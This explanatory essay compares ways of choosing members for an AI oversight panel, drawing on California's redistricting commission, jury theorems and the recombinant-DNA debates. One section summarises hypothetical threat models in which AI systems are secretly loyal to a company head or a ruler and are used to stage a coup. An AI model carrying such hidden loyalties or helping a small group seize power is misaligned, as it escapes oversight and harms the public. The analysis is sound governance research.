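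Members also tend to mistake similarity for quality. The members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, were good judges of physics but still excluded some of the best physicists. The society was founded in 1660 and didn't elect any women until 1945. In 1902, it turned down the physicist Hertha Ayrton because lawyers advised that a married woman couldn't be a fellow.

A small majority can also grow until no minority remains. Suppose eight members of a panel of twelve favour quick releases and four do not. Members serve for six years, two retire each year, and a majority of the remaining ten chooses their replacements. Even if the first two to retire both favour quick releases, that side still has six votes to four. If it always picks people who agree with it, all twelve members will favour quick releases after six years. This can happen without anyone planning it, because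 members who think they are right will naturally see agreement with them as a sign of good judgement.

Requiring new members to get votes from both sides would prevent this, though it might leave seats empty. Co-optation also can't supply the first members, so the founders need another method to choose them.

### Sortition

In theory, a lottery avoids the question of who chooses the selectors, because it has none. In practice, organisers of a citizens' assembly usually send invitations to randomly chosen addresses, ask those who reply for personal details, and then draw members so that the group matches the population on several characteristics.

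Bailey Flanigan and other computer scientists reported in *Nature* in 2021 that typically only 2–5% of people invited to join a citizens' assembly agree to take part. Climate Assembly UK did slightly better. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households in 2019, got about 1,750 volunteers, and selected 110 of them.

The balancing draw partly corrects for this. Suppose 600 people volunteer for 100 seats, and only 60 of them left school without qualifications, although a quarter of the population did. To fill 25 seats from that group, the organisers have to give each of its members about a 42% chance of selection, compared with about 14% for everyone else. When the draw has to match several characteristics at once, some volunteers can have almost no chance. Flanigan and colleagues designed a method that raises the lowest chances as far as the quotas allow.

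But organisers can balance a panel only on traits they measure. Suppose half the population trusts public institutions and 4% of that half reply to the invitation, while only 1% of the other half do. Then 80% of the volunteers will be people who trust public institutions, and matching them by age, sex and region may change that very little. Climate Assembly UK reduced this problem by also balancing its members by how worried they were about climate change. A lottery for an AI panel could do the same with attitudes to AI, if people answered before they learned what the question was for.

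#### The case for a lottery

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected legislatures with bodies chosen by lot. Each body would have about 300 members and cover one subject, such as agriculture or tax. Members would serve for three years, with a hundred leaving each year. They would meet several times a year, hear from experts and be well paid.

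Guerrero's main argument for choosing members by lot is that it makes capture less likely. Voters can't follow every issue closely enough to notice when a politician serves a rich interest, so paying a politician who may hold power for decades can be a good investment. Paying someone who has one vote in 300, on one subject, for three years is a much worse investment. Guerrero expects bodies chosen by lot to follow the public's wishes more closely than elected legislatures do, and to govern better.

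The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends lotteries for a different reason. In *Democratic Reason*, she treats a group's intelligence as depending on at least two things, its members' ability and their cognitive diversity (how differently they approach a problem). Studies of how little voters know measure only ability. She has since argued that elections tend to select people with similar backgrounds and habits of thought, while a random sample preserves the population's variety. If she is right, a panel chosen by lot could make up in variety some of what it lacks in ability. How much depends on the task and on how able the members are to start with.

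#### Competence and accountability

A lottery of the whole population doesn't raise members' average judgement above the public's. Guerrero's members would learn from experts, but this gives outside interests a new way to capture them. Slater reports that the philosopher Lachlan Umbers points out that rich interests could pay for favourable research, and that inexperienced members might be easier to mislead than career politicians. The risk is particularly great with AI because companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems. A company that can't buy 300 members might still sway them by influencing the few people who brief them.

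Members chosen by lot also don't stand for election, which frees them from campaign donors but removes the incentive that Landa and Pevnick's treatment model depends on. Guerrero would replace members regularly, which limits the damage any one group can do but doesn't punish anyone for a bad decision. Landemore would rely more on open proceedings and on letting citizens force a referendum.

According to Slater, the political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that rule by lot is still rule by a minority, even if the minority mirrors everyone else. Slater develops a similar objection with an imaginary AI called Landru, which designs better laws than any politician and responds at once to changes in public opinion. Slater thinks good government and responsiveness are not all that matters, because the public would not have authorised Landru's laws. He compares Landru to an assistant who orders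 new furniture without asking, which gives the employer a complaint even if it is exactly the furniture she would have chosen.

This argument also counts against appointment, examination and co-optation, unless someone with a claim to speak for the public can approve or reject what the body proposes. Slater accepts that lotteries and AI could help draft policies if a community could understand the policies and then authorised them, perhaps by a vote. In 2004, an assembly chosen mostly by lot proposed a new voting system for the Canadian province of British Columbia. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% voted for it, short of the 60% required, so the old system stayed. A proposal from a panel on AI could fail in the same way, and months of delay might matter much more.

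### Mixing lots with competence

The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has described an "enfranchisement lottery" that would make voters more competent without an examination. A lottery would take the vote away from nearly everyone. Those left would meet in small groups to study the choices on the ballot, and then vote. Everyone would have the same chance of being a voter, so no class or profession would gain from its schooling. Slater notes that López-Guerra nonetheless considers universal suffrage better than the version he discusses. Whoever runs the study groups could also slant them.

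The same idea might work better on a small scale. Founders could draw two hundred citizens by lot and let them choose the members of an AI panel. The citizens would first spend several weeks studying the panel's work and questioning the candidates. Unlike Downs's voter, each of them would have a good reason to read the candidates' records, because one vote in two hundred could easily affect the result.

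Brennan has suggested using a lottery earlier in the process, to pick a panel of ordinary citizens who would decide what a test of political competence should contain. People may know what someone needs to know to judge politics well even if they don't know it themselves, much as a patient can want a surgeon to understand anatomy. This answers the complaint that an elite would write the test to suit itself. It doesn't fully answer Estlund's objection, since a reasonable person could still reject the citizens' choice of what to test. The citizens would also need advice on what makes a good question, probably from experts.

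For more than five centuries from 1268, Venice chose its doge, the head of state, by combining lotteries with votes by small groups of electors. The Great Council drew thirty of its members by lot and reduced them by lot to nine, who chose forty others. Another lottery cut the forty to twelve, and the process continued until a final group of forty-one elected the doge. Families couldn't tell which electors to bribe until very late. However, the lotteries couldn't widen the pool, because all the candidates and electors came from a closed nobility.

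### The California Citizens Redistricting Commission

California combines nearly all of these methods to choose the people who draw its electoral districts. Politicians who draw their own districts can protect their seats, so voters narrowly approved an independent commission in 2008. Sonenshein records in *When the People Draw the Lines* that two years later voters extended its work to congressional seats by a wider margin and rejected a proposal to abolish it.

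According to *Redrawing California's Political Lines* (Gonzalez and Garcia, 2020), the state's redistricting law calls for commissioners with analytical skill, the ability to be impartial, and an appreciation of California's diverse people and geography. It also excludes people with recent political ties, such as candidates, lobbyists and large donors, and requires applicants to have kept the same party registration for five years.

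According to the California Citizens Redistricting Commission, applicants for its 14 seats first fill in a short form, then write essays and supply letters of recommendation. A panel of state auditors reviews the applications and names 60 finalists: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 people from neither party. Four legislative leaders may each strike two names from each group of 20. The State Auditor then draws eight commissioners by lot, and those eight choose the other six.

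The number of people who first applied in the 2020 round comes from UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Initiative (2020). The number who seemed eligible by mid-September 2019 comes from Times of San Diego's *Application period extended for citizen body that is California's answer to gerrymandering* (2019). The later figures come from Casellas, Minta and Grose's *The California Citizens Redistricting Commission* and the commission's *Final Six Members of 2020 Citizens Redistricting Commission Selected* (2020).

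| Stage | People | What reduced the number |
|---|---|---|
| First application | 20,724 | Own decision to apply |
| Provisionally eligible | 17,435 | Check of legal requirements |
| Complete second application | 2,003 | Essays, letters and applicants' persistence |
| Interview | 120 | Choice by three auditors |
| Finalists | 60 | Choice by the same auditors |
| Left after strikes and one withdrawal | 35 | Legislative leaders struck 24 |
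| First commissioners | 8 | Lottery: three Democrats, three Republicans, two others |
| Final commissioners | 6 more | Choice by the first eight: two from each group |

Far more people left the process at the paperwork stage than at the interviews. Only about one in nine of those provisionally eligible completed the second application, so the commission came from people who had time, confidence and someone to write them a letter.

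#### Who gained and lost at each stage

Latinos made up 39% of Californians but about 13% of complete applications. Casellas and colleagues found that the auditors raised the Latino share to 23% of the finalists. The share of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders rose from 9% to 23%, and the white share fell from 57% to 33%. This screen made the pool more diverse, unlike a high cutoff on a single test, probably because the auditors considered essays, interviews and applicants' appreciation of diversity.

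The legislative leaders then struck seven of the 14 Latino finalists (Gonzalez and Garcia count 13). The leaders held no open meetings about their strikes, so Casellas and colleagues couldn't tell who had removed whom. They recommend making the strikes more transparent or abolishing them.

None of the first eight commissioners was Latino. This was mostly bad luck, which is common when a lottery fills only eight seats. Ignoring the separate party groups, the chance of drawing no Latinos was about 13% with the strikes and would have been about 10% without them. Casellas and colleagues say that the lottery would probably have picked at least one Latino without the strikes, which is true, but it was also likely to pick one with them.

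The first eight members included no Latinos, but four of the six they then chose were Latino, making four out of 14. Co-optation usually makes a body less diverse, but here it corrected an imbalance that the lottery had produced by chance. The law required the eight to consider diversity, and new members needed at least five of their votes, including two from each main party and one from the others, so no side could choose them alone.

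#### How well the commission has worked

To approve a map, the commissioners need nine votes, three each from Democrats, Republicans and others. They have reached agreement in both rounds. The first commission drew 177 districts in eight months. Only about a third of voters knew about its work. Of those, over 66% approved of the maps, according to the League of Women Voters of California, which commissioned Sonenshein's study. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the new state Senate map had survived a legal challenge, and that Sonenshein thought the commission had too little time and no money for public outreach.

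Grose (2023) judged the second commission "fundamentally fair, open" in *Fair Maps in the State of California*, a report for two groups that favour independent redistricting. Casellas and colleagues found that the share of Latinos and Asian Americans among California's members of the US House was twice as high under the first commission's map as under the legislature's map of a decade earlier. The population was also changing, so the increase can't all be credited to the commission. The political scientists Vladimir Kogan and Eric McGhee (2012) thought the first commission's maps better than the legislature's in several ways, but expected only a modest increase in competitive seats.

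The first round also illustrates the danger Umbers describes. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2011 that Democratic politicians had arranged for supposedly local groups to ask the commission for districts that suited the party. Whether this changed the maps is disputed, but the commissioners' impartiality did not protect them from people who hid their interests.

These results are encouraging, but none of them shows that the screen found people with better judgement. Showing that would require comparing the commissioners with a group chosen by simple lottery, which nobody seems to have done.

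#### How voters set the map aside

In 2025, Texas Republicans redrew their state's congressional districts in the hope of winning five more seats. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, wanted to do the same for his party, but voters had given the commission the power to draw California's districts, so he needed their permission to take it back. According to CBS News' *California voters pass Prop 50 to redraw the state's congressional maps*, the legislature approved the measure, Proposition 50, in August, and it went to a special election on 4 November.

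The campaign for Prop 50 raised nearly $120 million, against $44 million for its opponents (Texas Public Radio, *California voters OK new congressional lines, boosting Democrats ahead of midterms*, 2025). The commission was still popular, but in late polls over 90% of Democrats supported the measure and over 90% of Republicans opposed it. The measure led by 63.8% to 36.2% in the partial count on election night (The Coast News, *California voters overwhelmingly approve Prop 50*). The new map covers elections up to 2030, after which the power to draw the map returns to the commission (KTVU, *Election Results*, 2025).

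Democrats did very well in California a year later, but observers disagree about whether they needed the new map. The Los Angeles Times article *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026) quotes a Republican consultant who thought they would have won anyway and the map's designer, who disagreed. Miller and Lathan say in *Democrats' blue wave beat Texas' GOP gerrymanders* that it isn't yet clear whether the five seats would have changed hands under the commission's lines.

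Voters set aside the commissioners' map because a rival state wasn't bound by anything similar, though hardly anyone argued that the map was bad. An AI panel would be vulnerable for the same reason. If one country's panel forbids a system that another country is about to build, politicians can praise the panel and still ask for an exception. Founding the commission by popular vote gave it some protection, since the legislature couldn't override it alone. It also meant that voters could take back the power they had given, which defenders of political equality would count as a strength.

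Founders who wanted to copy California's method for AI would need a substitute for party registration. California can balance its finalists by party because each applicant's party label has been on public record for at least five years. There is no such record of people's attitudes to AI, so candidates could claim whichever attitude the vacancy required. Past jobs, funding and published statements would be harder to fake, but relying on them would exclude people who had never worked on AI or written about it.

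The table compares the procedures as ways to fill an AI panel.

| Procedure | What stops the regress | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | An official who already holds power | Can weigh a whole career, and voters know whom to blame | Officials choose people who will agree with them |
| Examination | A fixed answer key and blind marking | Candidates need no patron | The key goes out of date, and nobody tests character |
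| Co-optation | The members already in place | Uses what colleagues know about each other | Members choose people like themselves |
| Sortition | Chance | Nobody can arrange the membership | Few people reply, and members depend on whoever briefs them |
| Citizens chosen by lot pick the members | Chance, followed by study | Selectors have time and a reason to compare candidates | Organisers can slant what the citizens learn |
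| Screen, strikes, lottery and co-optation (California) | Several selectors with different loyalties, and chance | No one group controls the result | Slow, demanding for applicants, and open to secret strikes |

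## How many members, how varied, and how hard to capture

California's commission has 14 members, and Guerrero's bodies chosen by lot would have about 300. The best-known mathematical argument about group size supports large groups, but only under conditions that a panel on AI may not meet.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet analysed groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his theorem in modern form. It assumes that one option is correct and that every member has the same probability, greater than 1/2, of choosing it. It also assumes that members are independent, so one member's error makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong. Under these conditions, larger groups are more likely to choose correctly (counting only odd sizes,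 to avoid ties), and the probability that they do so approaches 1 as the group grows.

Suppose that each of five experts is right 80% of the time. The probability that at least three are right is

(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five of the experts are right. If 101 citizens are each right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives their majority about a 98% chance of being right. The citizens' majority would therefore be right more often than the experts', although each expert is far more accurate than each citizen.

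Strnad (2025) points out in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that the theorem reverses when members are more often wrong than right, so adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member is right 45% of the time, a majority vote is right 41% of the time with five members and only 16% with 101. This could easily happen with AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists both expected much slower progress than occurred, and adding more people who shared that expectation would only have enlarged the majority for the wrong answer.

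Adding members can also make a group less accurate if they are less able than the existing ones. Three members who are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding two who are right 60% of the time lowers this to 87%, while adding two who are right 70% of the time raises it to 91%. The two newcomers help only if they are right more than two-thirds of the time. Founders who fill seats from the top of a list of test scores will eventually meet this problem, because each extra member comes from further down the list. Drawing lots avoids this, since the last person drawn is, on average, as able as the first.

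### When members make the same mistakes

A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it doesn't guarantee that the votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes will still be correlated if members have read the same evidence or learned to think about it in the same way. If a misleading safety report leads one member of an AI panel to the wrong conclusion, the others have probably read that report too.

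Suppose that in some cases all members follow the same signal, such as the report's summary, and that the signal is right as often as a single member would be. In the other cases, the members judge independently. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Share of cases in which all follow one signal | Five members, each right 80% of the time | 101 members, each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
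| None | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 90% | 87% |
| 60% | 86% | 75% |

The large group loses more accuracy because nearly all of its accuracy came from individual errors cancelling out, which can't happen when everyone makes the same error. The small group becomes more accurate than the large one once the common signal determines about 16% of cases.

But one group may share errors more often than the other. Five experts who trained in the same two laboratories might follow a common signal in 60% of cases, and 101 citizens from all over the country in only 30%. The experts would then be right 86% of the time and the citizens 87%, so the experts' greater ability would give them no advantage. The citizens could also be the ones who share errors more often, because members of a citizens' assembly usually learn about the subject from the same few speakers. Founders therefore have as much reason to ask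 where members get their opinions as how often they are right.

A dominant chair can do similar damage. If the other four experts each copy the chair half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the majority is right 83% of the time, barely more often than the chair alone.

Adding members cannot make up for misleading evidence. Suppose the evidence on AI systems points to the right answer in 90% of cases and the wrong one in 10%, and members tend to follow it. A very large group will be right in almost all of the 90% and wrong in almost all of the 10%. Such a panel would gain more from having a second laboratory test the system independently than from adding another fifty members.

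Discussion helps when members share everything they know, because each can then use all the evidence. But Strnad warns that a piece of information that spreads easily can outweigh others that don't. A vivid story about a model that lied to its testers will probably spread faster than a table of error rates. Members can reduce this risk a little by writing down their estimates and reasons before they meet.

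All these figures also depend on there being one correct option, which is doubtful for questions of value such as how much risk to impose on strangers.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Condorcet's theorem covers votes between two given options, but a panel may also have to invent something, such as safeguards for a new kind of AI system. The usual argument for variety in that kind of work comes from the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they found that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers.

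In their best-known simulation, each possible solution is a point on a ring with a random score. A solver's method is a short list of step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. She checks the point each step would take her to, moves if the score there is higher, and stops when none of her steps leads to an improvement. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped. According to The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*, random groups of 10, 20 and 40 did better on average than groups of the best solvers of the same size. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

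An example adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how this can happen. Four possible safety plans, A to D, are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The table shows which plan each person ends up with from each starting point.

| Starting plan | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25) | B | A | B |
| B (50) | B | C | B |
| C (75) | D | C | C |
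| D (100) | D | D | D |
| Average final score | 75 | 69 | 69 |

Ana is the best individual solver, but two people who think exactly like her still average 75, because both get stuck at B. Ana and Ben together reach D from every starting point, because Ana turns A into B, Ben turns B into C, and Ana turns C into D. Even Ben and Cleo, the two weaker solvers, average 81 as a team.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these steps:

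1. Every solver either improves a plan or leaves it alone.
2. For every plan except the best one, at least one kind of solver can improve it. A team with every kind of solver will therefore keep going until it reaches the best plan.
3. The pool contains unlimited copies of each kind, so a large enough random team will almost certainly include them all.
4. One kind of solver has the highest average score but sometimes fails. Because there are unlimited copies, the top scorers are all of this kind, and they all fail in the same places.

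The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". According to Romaniega, one of her points is that the theorem needs every solution to have a different score, an assumption Hong and Page did not state. Romaniega himself objects mainly to the copies. If the example has only one Ana, one Ben and one Cleo, the top two scorers are Ana and either Ben or Cleo, who are tied. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 87.5, compared with 85.4 for a random pair, so selection by ability now does better even though nobody's skills have changed.

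Romaniega proves a rival theorem, using assumptions he considers more realistic, in which ability trumps diversity. He also objects to Landemore's use of the original result to defend democracy, because that result requires all members to agree on how good each solution is, and people who disagree about AI often don't. But he accepts that diversity matters, and other scholars have defended Hong and Page against Thompson, mainly over the simulations. A mathematician can prove either conclusion by choosing suitable assumptions, so neither theorem is a good reason to prefer a lottery or an examination.

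In the original simulations, solvers search a ring of random scores, where knowing where one good solution is doesn't help them find others, so the "best" solvers have little that anyone would call expertise. Later simulations used smoother landscapes, in which similar solutions have similar scores, and groups of the best performers then did better. Diverse groups regained their lead when solvers had a wider range of methods. When members worked at the same time instead of taking turns, groups that mixed experts with non-experts did particularly well. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the original models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

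A modest point about teams still holds, which is that a member's value depends on who the other members are. Founders can use this if they give candidates a sample safety file, as suggested earlier. Suppose the file contains ten planted flaws. The two best candidates each find the same seven. A third candidate finds only five, but these include the three that both of the others missed. Founders who used the formula for the gain from a screen would choose the top two, who together find seven flaws. Either of those two, paired with the third candidate, would find all ten.

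Demographic balance may not supply this kind of variety. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains that Hong and Page meant differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them, not necessarily in race, sex or age.

### Easier to educate and easier to bribe

The commenter in the 2011 thread who said that a small group is easier to educate or bribe was broadly right on both counts. Giving each member a hundred hours of training takes 500 hours of members' time for a panel of five and 10,100 for a panel of 101. Members of the small panel also have a stronger incentive to study, of the kind Landa and Pevnick describe, because each is more likely to cast the deciding vote. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, that chance is 37.5% for a member of the panel of five and about 8% for a member of the panel of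 101.

Suppose a company needs to bribe a majority of members, and each attempt has a 5% chance of exposure. Bribing three members of five exposes the company with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Bribing 51 of 101 exposes it with probability 1 − 0.95⁵¹, or about 93%.

The difference is that large only if the company has to buy a whole majority. A large body is easiest to corrupt when the vote is closest. If 52 of the 101 members already intend to refuse a release and 49 to approve it, the company needs to change only two votes, and the risk of exposure falls to about 10%.

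Legal favours are also much less likely than bribes to cause a scandal. A hint about a future job might carry a 0.5% chance of one. At that rate, influencing 51 members would cause a scandal only 23% of the time. Umbers's worry about whoever briefs the members applies here too, since corrupting one official who writes the briefing for all 101 carries the same 5% risk as bribing one member.

A body's official size can also exaggerate how many people actually decide. Strnad describes the record of decentralised autonomous organisations, online bodies that run largely on code and let holders of their digital tokens vote on decisions. Few holders vote, and in 17 of 21 such organisations that researchers examined, fewer than ten holders or delegates controlled most of the voting rights. Members of an AI panel would presumably have one vote each, but if 80 of 101 stopped reading the papers and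 followed a few colleagues, a company would need to win over only those colleagues.

### Whom the members depend on

Someone who wants to control a panel may find it easier to pressure whoever can reappoint or dismiss its members. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, proposes a general theory of how people in office depend on those who keep them there. It argues that leaders mainly want to stay in power, so they look after the people whose support they need, called the winning coalition. This coalition may be a few generals and officials in a dictatorship, and is usually millions of voters in a democracy.

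Suppose a ruler has £100 million to spend. If he needs 50 supporters, he can give each £2 million, which will please them far more than a new water system. If he needs five million supporters, the same money comes to £20 each, so a water system worth £500 to each is a better way to keep their support. The theory predicts private favours where the coalition is small and public services where it is large, even if the rulers are equally selfish.

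The evidence for this is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of the statistical support disappeared once they controlled properly for how democratic each country was. The apparent effect of coalition size may therefore come from other features of democracy, such as a free press.

The incentive is still worth checking in an AI panel. If one minister can dismiss all 101 members, their number gives little protection against capture. Five members may be more independent if a minister and a legislature must both agree to remove them. Independence also depends on who controls the members' staff, budget and access to AI systems. A panel that can test a model only when the developer allows it depends on the developer, whoever appointed the members.

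### When rulers need hardly anyone

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) analyses how advanced AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs. At present, even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them might refuse. Forethought, a research organisation, identifies three ways in which AI could remove this check:

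- *Open loyalty.* A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems designed to obey him personally.
- *Secret loyalty.* The head of an AI company could have its systems build successors that secretly serve him, and those successors could build others. Some might eventually control weapons for an army that believed they were loyal to the state.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people could keep for themselves AI systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

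In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, the winning coalition could shrink almost to nothing. A ruler might then have no reason to please even his closest allies, whom he could also replace.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and Forethought says they require AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025. Secret loyalty also requires that auditors fail to notice it, which may depend on one company having a long lead over everyone else. Still, while a company that captures an ordinary regulator gets favourable rulings until someone replaces the members, a group that captured the body in control of the most powerful AI might be able to prevent anyone from replacing it.

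Even a panel set up to prevent misuse could become dangerous. Forethought considers a committee that interprets the rules AI systems must follow, with the systems trained to accept its decisions. If those systems were superhuman, widely deployed and completely obedient, the committee's members could stage a coup by interpreting the rules in their own favour. Supreme courts also interpret rules, but soldiers and officials would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government.

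Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, applies the worry to the governing board of the first project to build AGI. If AI then improved very quickly, the board could become a world government without anyone planning it. The note tentatively favours a coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting shares, under an interim agreement they would have to renegotiate after some years. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is only about a tenfold one.

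This is a good argument against one-person rule but a weak one for stopping at the coalition. The second step, from the coalition to a global democracy, is much larger when counted in people instead of multiples, because it brings in most of the world. The note's more practical argument is that the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy.

### Safeguards and what they cost

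Founders can reduce the risk of capture by requiring members to sell shares in AI companies, publish their income, and wait two years before working for a company they have judged. These rules will deter some of the best-informed candidates, and the public may have to pay members during the waiting period. The rules also won't screen out someone who owns no shares but has believed in a company's mission for ten years.

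A fixed, non-renewable term removes the temptation to vote for whatever will secure reappointment. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve a single term of eight years. However, a member who can't be reappointed has more reason to think about her next employer. The panel also loses experience. If members serve for four years and need a year to learn the job, they spend a quarter of their term learning it.

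Members also need protection from dismissal, but not so much that nobody can remove a corrupt or negligent one. One compromise is to require a stated reason and a two-thirds vote of the legislature to remove a member. This makes it hard for a minister to punish an unwelcome decision, but a member who is merely bad at the job will probably stay until her term ends.

Publishing the panel's reasons lets outsiders judge how careful it was, but may also reveal a weakness in an AI system to people who want to exploit it, so the panel might have to show some passages only to auditors and legislators. Publishing how each member voted is riskier, because it lets a briber confirm that a member voted as agreed. A secret ballot prevents this in a large body, but in a panel of five, a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote. The panel could publish each member's probability estimates under a code number,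 and an auditor could keep the list of names. The public could then compare the estimates with what happened, but couldn't hold individual members responsible for them.

Dividing power between two bodies protects against honest mistakes as well as bribery. Suppose a panel of five approves 6% of unsafe systems and rejects 6% of safe ones. If a second panel with the same error rates must also approve each release, and its mistakes are independent, the share of unsafe systems approved falls to about 0.4%, but the share of safe systems rejected rises to about 12%. This is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe system would do far more harm than rejecting a safe one. The benefit could be much smaller if both panels rely on the same laboratory.

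The second body could instead be 101 citizens chosen by lot, who would confirm or reject what the experts approved. A company that had to buy a majority of both would need 54 votes and would have about a 94% chance of being exposed. The experts would supply technical knowledge and the citizens would be hard to buy, but the citizens would need an adviser who didn't work for the experts.

Forethought recommends similar divisions inside AI projects and governments. It says no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, armed forces should buy their systems from several independent developers, and several people should have to approve sensitive research. It also wants auditors, employees and legislators from all major parties to have access to powerful systems, or at least to see how others use them. These measures would slow work down, and wider access to dangerous capabilities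 makes leaks more likely. Concentrating development in one project could reduce racing and improve security, but it would make a coup easier.

Each additional approval required makes a project easier to block. If four of five members must agree to a release, a company has to persuade four people, but a rival can block it by persuading two. Delay is much more dangerous when a system is already doing harm than when it is waiting for release. Founders could therefore let any two members order an immediate halt that expires after thirty days unless a majority renews it.

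## Two bodies that decided on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another, and copy the result in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether the new bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread a toxin, resistance to antibiotics or cancer. In 1975, scientists met in California to decide how the work could continue. A year later, a panel of residents considered the same research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

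### The scientists' moratorium

Concern about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after a colleague phoned to object. By 1973, a new enzyme had made joining DNA much easier, and biologists at a research meeting asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy put Berg in charge of the inquiry.

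*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, from 1975 to 1981, so he is judging events in which he took part. Berg chose six colleagues, and the group met for one day at MIT in April 1974. In July, they and four others asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside cells. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

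### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues say in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they invited people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or considering recombinant DNA research, and experts on its hazards. According to Fredrickson, Berg decided the final list. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

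David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, opened the meeting by saying that, for its purposes, hazards mattered more than benefits. The organisers left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. On the third day, participants received a letter in which Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

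Three working groups had drafted proposals. The virus group wanted most experiments to go ahead under existing rules for cancer viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist in the group, refused to sign and asked for a delay until there were safer ways of carrying the DNA. A day later the group issued a unanimous report that moved some way towards his position and endorsed two kinds of protection. Physical containment meant sealed equipment and restricted laboratories. Biological containment, championed by the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner, meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside. Some participants stayed up overnight that week to draft a plan for a safer virus.

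The organisers spent the last night writing a statement that matched the level of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. Berg hoped to avoid voting paragraph by paragraph, but Brenner forced a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and a large majority agreed that it should. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole text. Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, protested that he couldn't support wording he hadn't seen. Only four or five people voted against it.

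That near-unanimity is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, later said he had voted yes because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues. The evening before, a lawyer had alarmed the audience with talk of negligence suits and government inspectors, and Fredrickson thinks the talk made the scientists more determined to unite.

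The new NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, says the guidelines drew largely on the Asilomar discussions and that most members of the committee were biomedical researchers.

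### Why Cambridge stopped the work

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest kind, in a crowded part of the city. Several of its own biologists objected, and in June 1976 a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

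His questions at the public hearings were better than that remark suggests. He asked why the work should take place in one of the country's most densely populated cities when an isolated P4 laboratory might be safer. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that he also told the scientists to spell out their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It also asked for a review board. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered experiments at P3 and P4, but Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work.

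The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members himself, without an election or a lottery. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had turned down two other plans. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would spend its time trying to win over the neutral ones, and that a board of scientists would be hard to fill with people who hadn't already made up their minds. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life", including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse, a hospital administrator who was a nun, and a doctor specialising in infectious diseases.

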